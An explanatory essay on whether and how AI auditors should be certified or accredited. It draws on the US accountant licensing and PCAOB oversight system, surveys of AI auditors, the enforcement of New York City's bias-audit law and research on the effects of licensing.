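# Certification and accreditation of AI auditors

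## What an auditor's credential is, and how accountants get theirs

An auditor checks something against stated criteria and reports what they found. In a financial audit, the auditor examines a company's accounts. In an AI audit, the auditor examines an automated system, such as a program that scores job applicants, and the criteria may concern bias, accuracy, security or compliance with a law. AI auditing is much newer than financial auditing. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people and organisations in the field, found few widely adopted standards and little agreement on how to design an audit.

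A job applicant or regulator who reads an audit report sees the conclusion but very little of the work behind it, and cannot tell which tests the auditor skipped or which files the company withheld. The audited company knows more, and it often chooses and pays the auditor. HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that HireVue controlled the scope of the work and made readers sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could see the results. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and outsiders can't easily tell a lenient audit of a bad system from an honest audit of a good one.

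One response to this problem is a credential, with which a body that the reader has reason to trust vouches for the auditor. US accountants have had such a system since New York passed the first law on certified public accountants in 1896, and people who want credentials for AI auditors usually have something like it in mind.

### Licensing, certification and accreditation

Licensing is permission from a public authority that a person or firm must have to do the work lawfully. In certification of persons, a body states that an individual has met set requirements of knowledge and experience, but people without the certificate may still do the work. Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to audit or certify others.

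These arrangements can have two layers. For organic food in the United States, the Department of Agriculture accredits private certification bodies, which visit farms, compare what they find with the federal organic standard and issue certificates. A shopper who relies on the label therefore relies on both the department's check of the certifier and the certifier's check of the farm. The farm chooses and pays its certifier, as Raji and colleagues record. The same structure works for people. An accreditation body checks that a certification body runs a fair and relevant examination, and the certification body examines the candidates.

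Everyday usage is looser than these definitions. A certified public accountant, despite the name, holds a licence. Raji and colleagues use "accreditation" for any official recognition an auditor needs before doing an audit, which includes licensing. Both 2022 papers apply "accreditation" to individual auditors.

### Who counts as a third party

Auditors also sort audits by the auditor's relationship to the auditee. Both papers use "first-party audit" for a company's check of its own products by its own staff, but they disagree on the other terms.

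Raji and colleagues follow the older convention, in which a second-party audit is one where a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks a supplier, typically to see whether it has kept to the contract. A public agency buying an AI product might commission one to look for bias. In a third-party audit, an outsider is engaged specifically to do the audit, usually under standards set in advance. The auditee may hire and pay that outsider. One of their examples is the human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, for which Facebook hired the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility.

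*Who Audits the Auditors?* classifies any auditor under contract to the auditee as second-party. It reserves "third-party" for people with no contractual tie to the auditee, such as the ProPublica journalists who showed that a score for predicting reoffending falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Raji and colleagues consider such journalism valuable outside oversight, though it isn't conventionally called an audit.

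Under the stricter usage, the annual audit of a listed company's accounts is a second-party audit, because the company hires and pays the accountants. Under the older usage, it is the standard example of a third-party audit. This difference has already caused a dispute over an audit of pymetrics, another candidate-screening company. The researchers Wilson and Mislove examined the company's code as its contractors and presented the results at an academic conference. When pymetrics advertised a peer-reviewed "third-party audit", members of the conference community objected in an open letter that the company had funded the study and that its employees had co-written it.

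### How an accountant becomes a CPA

In the United States, each state or other jurisdiction licenses certified public accountants (CPAs) through its board of accountancy. An accountant without a licence may keep books or prepare tax returns but may not sign an audit opinion on a company's financial statements. Each state writes its own rules, but most stay close to the Uniform Accountancy Act, a model law that the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the profession's main association, maintains with the National Association of State Boards of Accountancy (NASBA).

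The candidate starts with a degree. For decades most states asked for 150 credit hours of college study, in effect a fifth year on top of the 120 hours of a bachelor's degree. In 2025 the two associations added another route to the model law. Liger-Burton (2025), in *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility*, sets out the choices as they now stand:

| Education | Experience | Examination |
|---|---|---|
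| Graduate degree in accounting | 1 year | CPA Exam |
| Bachelor's degree in accounting plus 30 credit hours (150 in all) | 1 year | CPA Exam |
| Bachelor's degree in accounting (120 credit hours) | 2 years | CPA Exam |

States have quickly adopted the shorter course of study. Ohio was the first to legislate for it, in January 2025, and about 42 states and Puerto Rico had such laws by 10 June 2026, according to CFO Dive's running tracker, *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025). States without one at the start of that month included Florida, Massachusetts and Michigan. New rules took effect in ten states on 1 January 2026, while those in California, Indiana and Illinois take effect in January 2027, according to Going Concern's *These Are the Ten States Where CPA Licensure Rules Changed*.

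Legislators acted mainly because employers were short of accountants. Critics of the change think the longer course prepares people better for both the examination and the job. Some recruiters seem to agree. One graduate told CFO Dive that firms still said they wanted the 150 hours. Researchers have separately studied whether the fifth year produced better audits. The episode shows that how strict the entry requirements are depends partly on how many new accountants the profession needs.

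Every candidate takes the Uniform CPA Examination, which has three compulsory sections, on auditing, financial reporting, and taxation and regulation, and a fourth that the candidate chooses from business analysis, information systems and tax planning. The candidate must also work under supervision for the required one or two years, as the AICPA's *Education Pathways* explains. Many states accept a year in industry, government or teaching if the work draws on accounting skills, so a new CPA may never have taken part in an audit.

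The state board then grants the licence. To keep it, a CPA must complete continuing education, commonly about 40 hours a year, and follow rules of professional conduct. A board that finds a breach can reprimand the accountant, or suspend or revoke the licence.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

All of this was in place when Enron, then the seventh largest company in the United States, went bankrupt in December 2001, six weeks after announcing it was restating $1 billion of earnings. Licensed accountants from Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms, had audited its books.

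The trouble lay in parts of the system that an accountant's licence did not cover, including how audit firms made their money. Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting and other non-audit work than for the audit, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*, so it had a lot to lose if it fell out with its client. In 2000, Arthur Levitt, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, had tried to limit such consulting, but Congress rebuffed him.

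The other was that nobody with legal power routinely checked the auditors' work. Since 1977 a five-member Public Oversight Board had run a programme of peer review, in which accounting firms reviewed one another. The board got most of its funds from the profession, had no legal authority, and relied on the firms to cooperate voluntarily. Shaun O'Malley, a former chairman of the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, called the whole arrangement "extensive, Byzantine, and insufficient" in evidence quoted in the Senate Banking Committee's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002). Enron was not an isolated case. Between January 1997 and June 2002 about one listed company in ten announced at least one restatement of its accounts, and all five of the biggest accounting firms had clients among the serious failures.

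Andersen did lose its credential, but through a criminal case about destroyed documents, with no finding on the quality of its audits. In March 2002 the Department of Justice indicted the firm for shredding documents about the Enron audit. A jury convicted it of obstruction of justice on 15 June, and by the end of August it had stopped all audit work, as the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported. The firm, which had once employed 85,000 people worldwide, had to surrender its licences to practise. Three years later the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, too late to save it. The sanction fell on the entire firm and left large companies with four big auditors to choose from instead of five.

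Reform might still have stalled in the Senate if the telephone company WorldCom had not disclosed on 25 June 2002 that it had overstated its 2001 earnings by more than $3.8 billion. The Senate passed its bill 97–0 the next month, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

### The oversight board for audit firms

The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under the U.S. Code it is a nonprofit corporation, not a government agency, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Exactly two of its five members must be current or former CPAs, which keeps the profession in a minority on the body that oversees it. Members serve full time and may not take money from accounting firms except fixed retirement payments. Listed companies and securities brokers and dealers fund the board through a levy.

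The board's authority over audit firms begins with registration. A firm must register with the board before it can lawfully prepare or issue an audit report on a listed company, broker or dealer. Registration therefore acts as a licence for the firm, in addition to the state licences its accountants hold. An applicant must name each listed company, broker or dealer it audits and state what each one paid for auditing, other accounting services and non-audit services. Those figures would have shown Andersen's conflict of interest in auditing Enron on a single form.

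The board then inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. It picks the audits to examine partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. Inspectors read the working papers, interview the staff who did the audit, notify the firm in writing of any apparent deficiency and consider its reply. They also look at the firm's quality control, meaning how it supervises its own work. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* states that inspectors see only portions of selected audits, do not try to find every fault, and do not mean their reports as an overall rating of the firm.

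The board can also investigate and punish. It can censure a firm or an individual, require training, suspend or revoke a firm's registration, or bar a person from working for any registered firm. The maximum fines written into the U.S. Code are $100,000 for an individual and $2 million for a firm, or $750,000 and $15 million if the conduct was intentional or reckless, or if negligence was repeated. Revocations and bars require the same degree of fault. The board reports each sanction to the state authorities that license the accountant, so a federal finding can lead to the loss of a state licence. But the process is slow and mostly private. Hearings are normally closed, and an appeal to the SEC suspends the penalty. The public does not learn of the charge until the appeals are over. The SEC Historical Society observes that this gives firms a reason to litigate, sometimes for years.

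Sarbanes-Oxley also restricted the consulting that a firm may sell to a company it audits, and required the partner in charge of an audit to rotate. But the listed company still chooses and pays its auditor, which is the source of the problem.

At the end of 2026, the PCAOB is keeping its powers but changing how it uses them. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board's plan for 2026 to 2030 is to overhaul inspections and registration and to direct enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. A board member's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* adds that inspectors will concentrate more on firms' quality control systems. The 2027 budget, which still needs the SEC's approval, is a little below the $362.1 million that the PCAOB (2025) approved for 2026.

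The rules for those systems have been in dispute. In June 2026 the board proposed rescinding parts of a standard it had adopted in 2024, including a requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved an amended standard on 2 November, and it takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

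### What a credential can do

The accountants' system combines several functions that another credential could have separately. One is testing competence at entry. A degree, an examination and a period of supervised work give some assurance of what a person knew and could do when they were licensed. A private certification body can provide that assurance without legal backing.

A credential can also include rules of conduct, such as limits on selling other services to the auditee. These rules apply long after the examination and can deal with conflicts of interest that no examination would detect. A private body can also write such rules and make its members promise to follow them.

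It is harder for a private certification body to remove auditors from practice, because an auditor who loses a voluntary certificate can keep auditing for any client who does not ask to see one. A licensing authority can stop the auditor from working altogether. To do so fairly, it has to know which auditors deserve it, and this requires a right to inspect their working papers. The accountants' overseers did not have that right by law until 2002.

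## "Who Audits the Auditors?": what people in AI auditing said about accreditation

In the autumn of 2021 Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed people involved in AI auditing about how they worked and what rules they wanted. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports the results. The study came from the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group that Buolamwini founded.

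The three researchers first listed 438 people at 189 organisations who were involved in AI auditing, including auditors at large technology companies, academics, campaigners and regulators. They held ten interviews with leading figures and used these to write a questionnaire, which was open for five weeks and received 152 responses. Only 57 came from people on the list. The other 95 came through a link the researchers had posted on social media and in the League's newsletter.

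Only 56 of the 152 respondents had taken part in an audit of an AI system. Most described themselves as researchers or advocates, and three were regulators. Ninety were in the United States, 18 in the EU, 16 in the UK, and one each in Africa, Asia and South America. People who read the newsletter of a group that campaigns against biased algorithms probably want more regulation than the average auditor does. The percentages are best read as the views of an engaged group, mostly in a few rich countries, in 2021.

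### Home-made methods and unpublished audits

Only 7% of the auditors said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. That is probably three people, since between 43 and 46 auditors answered questions of this kind. Most of the others had built their own methods, often for one use, and 38% used none of the ready-made software for measuring fairness. Nearly four in five checked how accurate or fair a system was on sample data, but only about half checked whether people it harmed had a way to report the harm. Two auditors could therefore pass the same hiring tool after examining quite different parts of it.

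Readers could seldom find out what an auditor had examined. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven linked to some documentation and four to the results of an audit. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing this information, and Costanza-Chock told Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased. Could auditors lend a hand?* (2022) that auditors working under contract almost always sign one. The researchers also asked who the best auditors were, and everyone named by more than one respondent had published at least one audit. Published work can evidently build an auditor's reputation, but most auditors had none to show, and a credential would be most useful to readers who have no published work to judge.

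Some interviewees doubted their peers. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, the consultancy that audited HireVue, feared that some people in the field were technically competent but naive, and that a company could mislead them by asking for a conveniently narrow audit. Liz O'Sullivan, chief executive of the audit company Parity, worried that if the law simply required "audits", disingenuous businesses would rush to supply them.

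All this makes a credential look necessary, but it also shows how hard it would have been to create one in 2021. Candidates for the accountant's licence are examined on existing accounting and auditing standards, whereas an internal audit lead at a social media company told the researchers that AI auditing had "literally no standards". Methods that auditors devise themselves are not necessarily bad, however. Reid Blackman of the consultancy Virtue pointed out that a system can't satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness at once, so somebody has to judge which one suits the case. Respondents were also almost evenly split on whether the law should define what an audit is (47%) or only provide standards and guidelines (53%). O'Neil was among those who feared a legal definition would be too narrow. Anyone writing an examination for AI auditors would have had to take a side in that dispute.

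### Near the bottom of thirteen options

The researchers then asked all 152 respondents to rank 13 possible regulatory measures. A law requiring AI audits came first. A duty to notify people when an automated system makes decisions about them came second, and systematic reporting of harmful incidents third. The three least popular measures were a central body to oversee AI systems, formal accreditation of AI auditors, and certification of AI systems that had passed an audit. Seventy-five respondents, about half, put accreditation of auditors last.

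The ranking is weaker evidence against accreditation than it sounds, because even someone who wanted all 13 measures had to put one of them last. The answers to direct questions about other measures are easier to interpret. Of the respondents, 95% thought the law should require audits of some or all AI systems, and 82% thought it should require companies to disclose at least some of the results. For accreditation, the paper gives only the ranking, which doesn't show how many respondents opposed it and how many merely thought other measures were more urgent.

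There were good reasons to think other problems were more urgent than accreditation. The auditors said the main obstacles to their work were companies' refusal to be audited and the high cost of audits. Even when an audit went ahead, 65% of auditors said they lacked a commitment from the company to fix what they found within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that the company never made. Accredited auditors would have met the same refusals. Accreditation also matters less while audits are voluntary, because a company that doesn't want a rigorous audit can go without one.

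The published results of "Who Audits the Auditors?" do not show whether auditors, who would have to be accredited, liked accreditation less than other participants did. Of the 75 people who ranked it last, at least 19 were not auditors, because only 56 auditors took part. Beyond that, the figure fits almost any distribution of opinion among auditors. The closest evidence is a remark that the recommendations on accreditation and on involving affected communities were more controversial among practitioners than the paper's other four. This does not show that auditors as a group opposed accreditation.

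### Recommendation six

The researchers kept accreditation on their list despite the ranking, though in a cautious form. The sixth recommendation in *Who Audits the Auditors?* is to "formalize evaluation and, potentially, accreditation of algorithmic auditors". The researchers firmly recommend only that auditors be evaluated in an organised way. They leave open whether auditors who do well should then receive a formal status, and whether auditors without that status could go on working, so the wording would cover a voluntary certificate as well as a licence.

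The caution comes from two objections that the researchers thought legitimate. One is that accreditation could become a rubber stamp. If an accreditation body approves nearly everyone who applies, weak auditors gain a respectable title, and readers may trust a bad audit more than they would if the auditor were unaccredited. The naive auditors O'Neil worried about make this harder to avoid, because they have the skills to pass a technical exam but do not notice when a client is steering them.

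The other concern is that accreditation could shut out independent researchers, investigative journalists, civil society organisations and community groups. Some of these people have been subject to a harmful system themselves and are highly motivated to expose it, but they may lack the money and formal qualifications an accreditation body would require. They already face some legal risk. A journalist who audits systems from outside told the researchers that the biggest barrier was probably the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that some courts have applied to people who collect data from websites in violation of the terms of service.

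The force of the second objection depends on what only accredited auditors would be allowed to do. Only a licensed accountant can sign an audit opinion, but a journalist can still examine a company's accounts and publish what they find. A licence to sign the audits that AI laws require could work the same way. Companies could still easily dismiss a critic as unaccredited, though, and if accreditation also brought access to data, outsiders would fall further behind. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and other colleagues answered the objection by proposing to certify public-interest groups and journalists too.

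"Who Audits the Auditors?" suggests three kinds of body that might accredit auditors or guide those who do: a professional organisation of AI auditors, a public agency, and an international standards-setting body. It doesn't choose between them, and they could share the work. A professional organisation could act faster than a public agency and would understand auditing better, but it would depend on the people it judged, as the accountants' Public Oversight Board did before Enron's collapse.

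Whether or not auditors are accredited, the researchers want investment in courses, mentoring, and better tools and technical frameworks to bring more people, and a wider range of people, into the field. This avoids both objections to accreditation, since training doesn't give weak auditors an official title or keep anyone out.

### New York's audit law asked for no credential

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* soon put into practice the two measures that respondents had ranked highest and the disclosure that most of them wanted, but it left out accreditation. The law requires a "bias audit," which it defines as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, of automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use such a tool.

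The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to its guidance for employers, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department has no list of approved auditors, and auditors do not need its approval. An auditor is not independent if they work for the employer or the tool's vendor, helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. The guidance does not require auditors to have any training, experience or knowledge.

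The auditor must calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divide each rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.6. Under a long-standing federal guideline, a ratio below 0.8 may prompt regulators to look more closely. The New York law sets no minimum and does not require an employer to stop using a tool because of its ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

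*Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews, held between July and December 2023, with 16 experts and practitioners working under the law. The interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and they based their own claims to legitimacy on backgrounds as different as social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. Some prepared companies for audits, some conducted audits, some advised on how to reduce any bias found, and some certified that another auditor had done the work properly. Several did more than one of these jobs. Two interviewees contrasted this overlap with the Sarbanes-Oxley limits on consulting. Others thought that working closely with a client made for a better audit, and two said that wider advisory work paid better than helping with the audit alone.

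A credential might have prevented some of what the interviewees described. The city's rules forbid auditors to guess a candidate's race or sex, yet interviewees said that auditors often inferred both from names. One client that had no data on sex assumed that half its candidates were men and half women. A properly trained auditor would know that such figures are worthless, and one who could lose a licence for using them would have a strong reason to refuse. The choice of data is harder to police. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", because the guidance hardly dealt with sampling. Preventing that would require a standard for selecting data and someone with the right to inspect the auditor's files, since a dishonest auditor could still pass an examination.

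*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, by Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) at the audit firm BABL AI, makes a similar complaint. The firm has performed audits under the New York law. The paper observes that legislators have concentrated on auditors' independence and offered little on their qualifications or on quality control, and it argues that auditors need standardised training and accreditation. An established firm could gain from a rule that kept out less qualified competitors, but *Auditing Work* reached much the same view from its interviews and recommended standards of practice for auditors, and perhaps an equivalent of the PCAOB.

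### Few audits, and little checking of them

The law's most visible failure is that few audits have appeared, which has almost nothing to do with auditors' credentials. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 bias audits by early November 2024, in a city with many thousands of employers.

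A missing report doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and the employer decides whether its tool does. Two employers can buy the same product and reach opposite conclusions. According to *Auditing Work*, vendors lobbied for narrower definitions, and civil society groups unsuccessfully asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test. When an audit went ahead, the vendor often held the data and was reluctant to release it, since the law puts duties only on the employer. A better-qualified auditor could do nothing about an employer that had decided the law didn't cover its tool, and little about a vendor that refused to cooperate.

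The city did little to challenge employers' decisions. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test complaints that the Comptroller's staff phoned in to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

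Those 17 are the best evidence on how far a credential would have helped. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that they concerned the quality of the audit, the independence of the auditor, the data and methods, and the publication of results. Better-trained auditors would presumably have avoided some of the faults in quality and method, but the city already had rules on independence and needed only to apply them. Some employers, for instance, had early audits done by another of their own departments, believing that it counted as independent, which guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection rules out. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells audits under the law, don't give a count for each type of fault, so it isn't possible to tell exactly how many came from poor training and how many from unenforced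 rules.

Weak enforcement would also have undermined a credential, because a department that saw so little wrong with the audits it read would have had few auditors to report to a licensing authority. The department could have asked the city's technology office for expert help with these judgments but did not. After the Comptroller's report, it agreed to adopt 10 of 13 recommendations in full, including consulting that office. Citing limited resources, it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified.

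In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still describing "enforcement gaps" under the law. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decision-making one of his early priorities. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools now. If the department starts to catch bad audits, it can penalise the employers that relied on them, but the auditors have no licence or approval that it could withdraw.

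## The "Outsider Oversight" proposal and the evidence on credentials

About a year before New York began enforcing its law, *Outsider Oversight* proposed a system in which AI auditors would hold a credential and could lose it. Deborah Raji, who had also worked on "Who Audits the Auditors?", wrote the paper with Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho of Stanford University. They disputed the assumption that requiring audits is enough to hold companies to account. If a company picks and pays its auditor and decides what the auditor may examine, the audit may be no more reliable than the company's check of its own products. They thought AI policy had ignored other industries' decades of experience with this problem.

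### Thirteen audit schemes

They compared 13 existing schemes, mostly American. For each they recorded how it selects what to audit, who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, whether the auditor needs official recognition before starting, and what happens to the results. On accreditation, the schemes divide like this:

| Type of audit | Who picks and pays the auditor | What auditors check | Accreditation required? |
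|---|---|---|---|
| First-party | Auditee | Software quality; a company's own environmental compliance | No |
| Second-party | Auditee | Confectionery suppliers | No |
| Third-party | Auditee | Telecoms equipment; medical devices; children's products; organic food; company accounts; greenhouse gas reports in California | Yes, in all six |
| Third-party | Regulator | Aviation whistleblowers' disclosures; clinical trials; drugs already on sale; nursing homes | No, in all four |

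The pattern probably exists because a regulator can train, supervise and dismiss its own inspectors, but gives up that control when it lets companies choose private auditors. Accreditation at least lets it limit whom they can choose. Readers also have less information for judging private audits. Of the six schemes that require accreditation, Raji and colleagues list only California's greenhouse gas checks as requiring publication of the audit's contents.

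The comparison covers the schemes' rules and not their results, so the pattern does not show that accreditation works. It also includes no third-party scheme with unaccredited private auditors to compare with the six. One of the six is the audit of company accounts, and Enron's auditors were licensed. Legislators may have added accreditation because it worked elsewhere, or simply because they usually do so when they let companies choose their auditors.

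### Why a professional organisation and not a licence

Raji and colleagues make accreditation a main recommendation, together with training and common standards, although it ranked near the bottom of the survey in "Who Audits the Auditors?" They would rather have a professional organisation accredit AI auditors than have the state license them, for three reasons. Demand for AI audits will probably grow quickly, and licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service. Government agencies lack the staff and expertise to inspect AI systems themselves. And private accreditation does not rule out public oversight, which Congress added for accountants after Enron.

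Only the point about supply counts against licensing in particular. A state can license private auditors without inspecting any AI systems itself, as it does with accountants, and it can also add an oversight board to a licensing system. The 13 schemes offer little support for a professional organisation either. In at least three of the six that require accreditation, a public authority grants it in a process much like licensing: the Department of Agriculture approves organic certifiers, the California Air Resources Board approves the firms that check greenhouse gas reports, and states license accountants.

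The proposal gives public authorities a role through an audit oversight board modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board could sit inside an agency or be a separate public-interest body. It would monitor auditors and set the scope and standards of their work. It could discipline auditors who broke the rules, stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit, and make them rotate between clients. It might also vet auditors before they receive confidential access. Companies can give such access without handing over their models, as they do when the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, tests face recognition systems through an interface.

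The proposal to certify journalists, public-interest groups and law firms was partly a response to laws and bills of the time that would have given only academics access to data. Academics tend to study what is new to their field, which may not be what worries the people a system affects. Certified outsiders could also get some protection from lawsuits if they followed professional standards, which could make a credential worth having for a journalist who risks prosecution for collecting data from a website.

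Under the proposal, auditors could lose their credential if they sold an auditee's information to competitors, used the data for other purposes or failed to keep it secure. These offences all harm the auditee. The proposal leaves lenient audits, which harm the public, to the oversight board's general power to discipline auditors. Food safety offers a stricter model, in which the Food and Drug Administration may withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a supplier the auditor certified is later linked to an outbreak of illness.

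### What stricter entry rules did for accountants

Economists can test how entry rules affect accountants because US states changed their rules at different times. In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, Barrios (2021) studied the 150-hour rule, which requires a fifth year of college. Florida began to require it in 1983, and every other state later did the same. Barrios compared universities in states with the rule to those in states that had not yet adopted it. The rule reduced the number of first-time CPA exam takers by about 15%.

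The number of candidates who passed all four sections at one sitting fell by 10%, and the number who failed all four fell by 14%. The difference between these declines was not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that the extra year of college raised quality by keeping out mainly weak candidates. Strong candidates may have had better-paid alternatives to another year of study.

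Barrios also used online résumés to follow the careers of about 17,600 CPAs in 11 states. Those who had entered under the rule were not promoted or made partner any sooner, and they did not stay longer with their employers or in public accounting. Promotion is an indirect measure of how well someone audits, although Barrios found that it was associated with better audit outcomes at the state level. The résumés may also contain errors. Most states let candidates fill the added hours with almost any subject, so more relevant coursework might have produced better results.

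Le and Shah (2026), in *Occupation-Specific Education Requirements and Occupational Silos*, examined that last possibility. Some states had raised the number of compulsory accounting credits along with the total, while others, such as Indiana and Alaska, had raised only the total. Where states required more accounting, neither exam performance nor the number of misconduct cases changed significantly. CPAs there were, if anything, more likely to reach senior positions, so the courses may have taught them something useful. But they earned less on average and moved less often into other kinds of work, and those states had fewer CPA licences.

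Sutherland and colleagues (2023), in *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor*, found that the fifth year reduced entry 13% more among minority candidates than among others. Their data on parents' income and financial aid suggest that money was part of the reason. A costly course for AI auditors could likewise exclude many of the people Raji and colleagues want to bring in.

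Loosening licensing rules for accountants seems to have done little harm. *Labor Market Effects of Spatial Licensing Requirements* (Cascino, Tamayo and Vetter, 2021) examines "CPA mobility" laws, which removed licensing barriers to working across state lines. After states adopted these laws, accountants' wages and the prices of their services fell, but quality did not deteriorate. Research on other occupations also gives little support for strict licensing. Raji and colleagues cite work that found no improvement in patients' average dental health under tougher rules for dentists, and mixed results for teachers.

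But the accounting studies compare licensed accountants with other licensed accountants. They test the effect of another year of college, or of a barrier between states, when everyone already has a degree, has passed an exam and has worked under supervision. They do not show what would happen if anyone could sign an audit opinion, which is closer to the situation in AI auditing. A first basic test of competence might do much more good there than a fifth year of college did for accountants.

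*Reducing a Barrier to Entry* describes a study of an online market for home services, where a provider's licence mattered less to customers than reviews and prices. Readers of AI audits cannot rely on such substitutes for credentials, because they cannot check an audit the way a homeowner can usually see whether a repair worked.

### An invented example

Suppose there are 100 AI auditors, 60 of them competent. If they had to take an exam, 90% of the competent auditors and 30% of the rest would pass. Alternatively, a compulsory year of study would drive away 10% of the competent auditors and 14% of the rest. Those last two percentages are what Barrios found for strong and weak exam candidates, and the other numbers are made up.

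| Entry rule | Competent | Weak | Total | Share competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| Exam | 54 | 12 | 66 | 82% |
| Compulsory year of study | 54 | 34 | 88 | 61% |

The exam helps a company that wants a good audit but can't judge auditors itself. If the company picks an auditor at random, the exam raises its chance of getting a competent one from 60% to 82%. The year of study hardly changes those odds, because it removes good and bad auditors in similar proportions.

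Even the exam has drawbacks. It cuts the supply of auditors by a third and excludes six competent people, so audits may cost more and take longer to arrange. It also certifies 12 weak auditors, and a company that wants a weak audit needs to hire only one of them.

### Training and peer review

There is better evidence for training after entry. Clothing and toy brands often hire auditing firms to check whether their suppliers use child labour or lock fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits by one large firm at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same factory by different teams, which the firm had formed mainly based on languages and availability.

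Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. Teams recorded more when their best-trained member had taken more of the firm's own courses in auditing skills, such as how to detect a manipulated payroll. Seven more courses were associated with about one more violation. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no significant difference, and neither did training in the rules of a particular certification scheme. The study counts reported violations, which may differ from the actual number, and the training was not randomly assigned. Still, it suggests that a credential for AI auditors should test whether candidates can find faults in a real system, and that an academic degree is a poor substitute for such a test.

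Ho, who wrote "Outsider Oversight" with three others, had earlier helped to run a randomised trial of peer review among food safety inspectors in King County, which includes Seattle. According to Stanford Law School, half of the inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly selected colleague. They took turns conducting the inspection, and each scored the violations independently. They disagreed 60% of the time. The department used these disagreements to write guidance and train staff in weekly sessions.

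After the inspectors in the trial went back to inspecting alone, they recorded 17% to 19% more violations than their colleagues. The increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, according to *Stanford Lawyer*, so inspections also became more consistent. The county has since made peer review standard practice.

All these inspectors worked for one department under one health code. AI auditors, many of whom devise their own methods, would probably disagree even more. Having two of them test the same system separately would be a fairly cheap way to find out. However, peer review among accounting firms did not prevent the Enron scandal. The King County inspectors may have responded so well to seeing where colleagues were stricter partly because they had no clients to lose.

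### Inspecting the auditors

Inspection can deal with weak auditors who have passed the exam. Raji and colleagues cite a 2011 study by DeFond and Lennox, which found that PCAOB inspections improved audit quality by prompting lower-quality auditors to leave the market. The 150-hour rule had driven away strong and weak candidates alike, because everyone had to spend time and money on an additional year of college, whereas inspection mainly threatens auditors whose work is bad. In the invented example, inspectors who removed six of the 12 weak auditors would raise the competent share from 82% to 90%.

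Sarbanes-Oxley changed several other rules for auditors at the same time, so inspection may not explain all of the improvement. But a 2016 study by Lamoreaux, which Raji and colleagues also cite, found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better audits than those it had no permission to inspect, typically auditors of foreign companies.

An exam can screen out weak candidates only if people take it honestly, and staff at some accounting firms have cheated in ethics exams and internal training. Punishment seems to matter too. In *Audit Quality Following Regulatory Enforcement*, Guo studied how regulators responded to this cheating and concluded that enforcement led auditors to put in more effort and do better audits. Guo also found that it affected audit quality at other firms in the same country.

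### When the auditee chooses and pays

The strongest evidence on the limits of credentials comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must commission a yearly environmental audit. Each four-person audit team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to be recertified every two years. The regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report, but the factories chose and paid the auditors.

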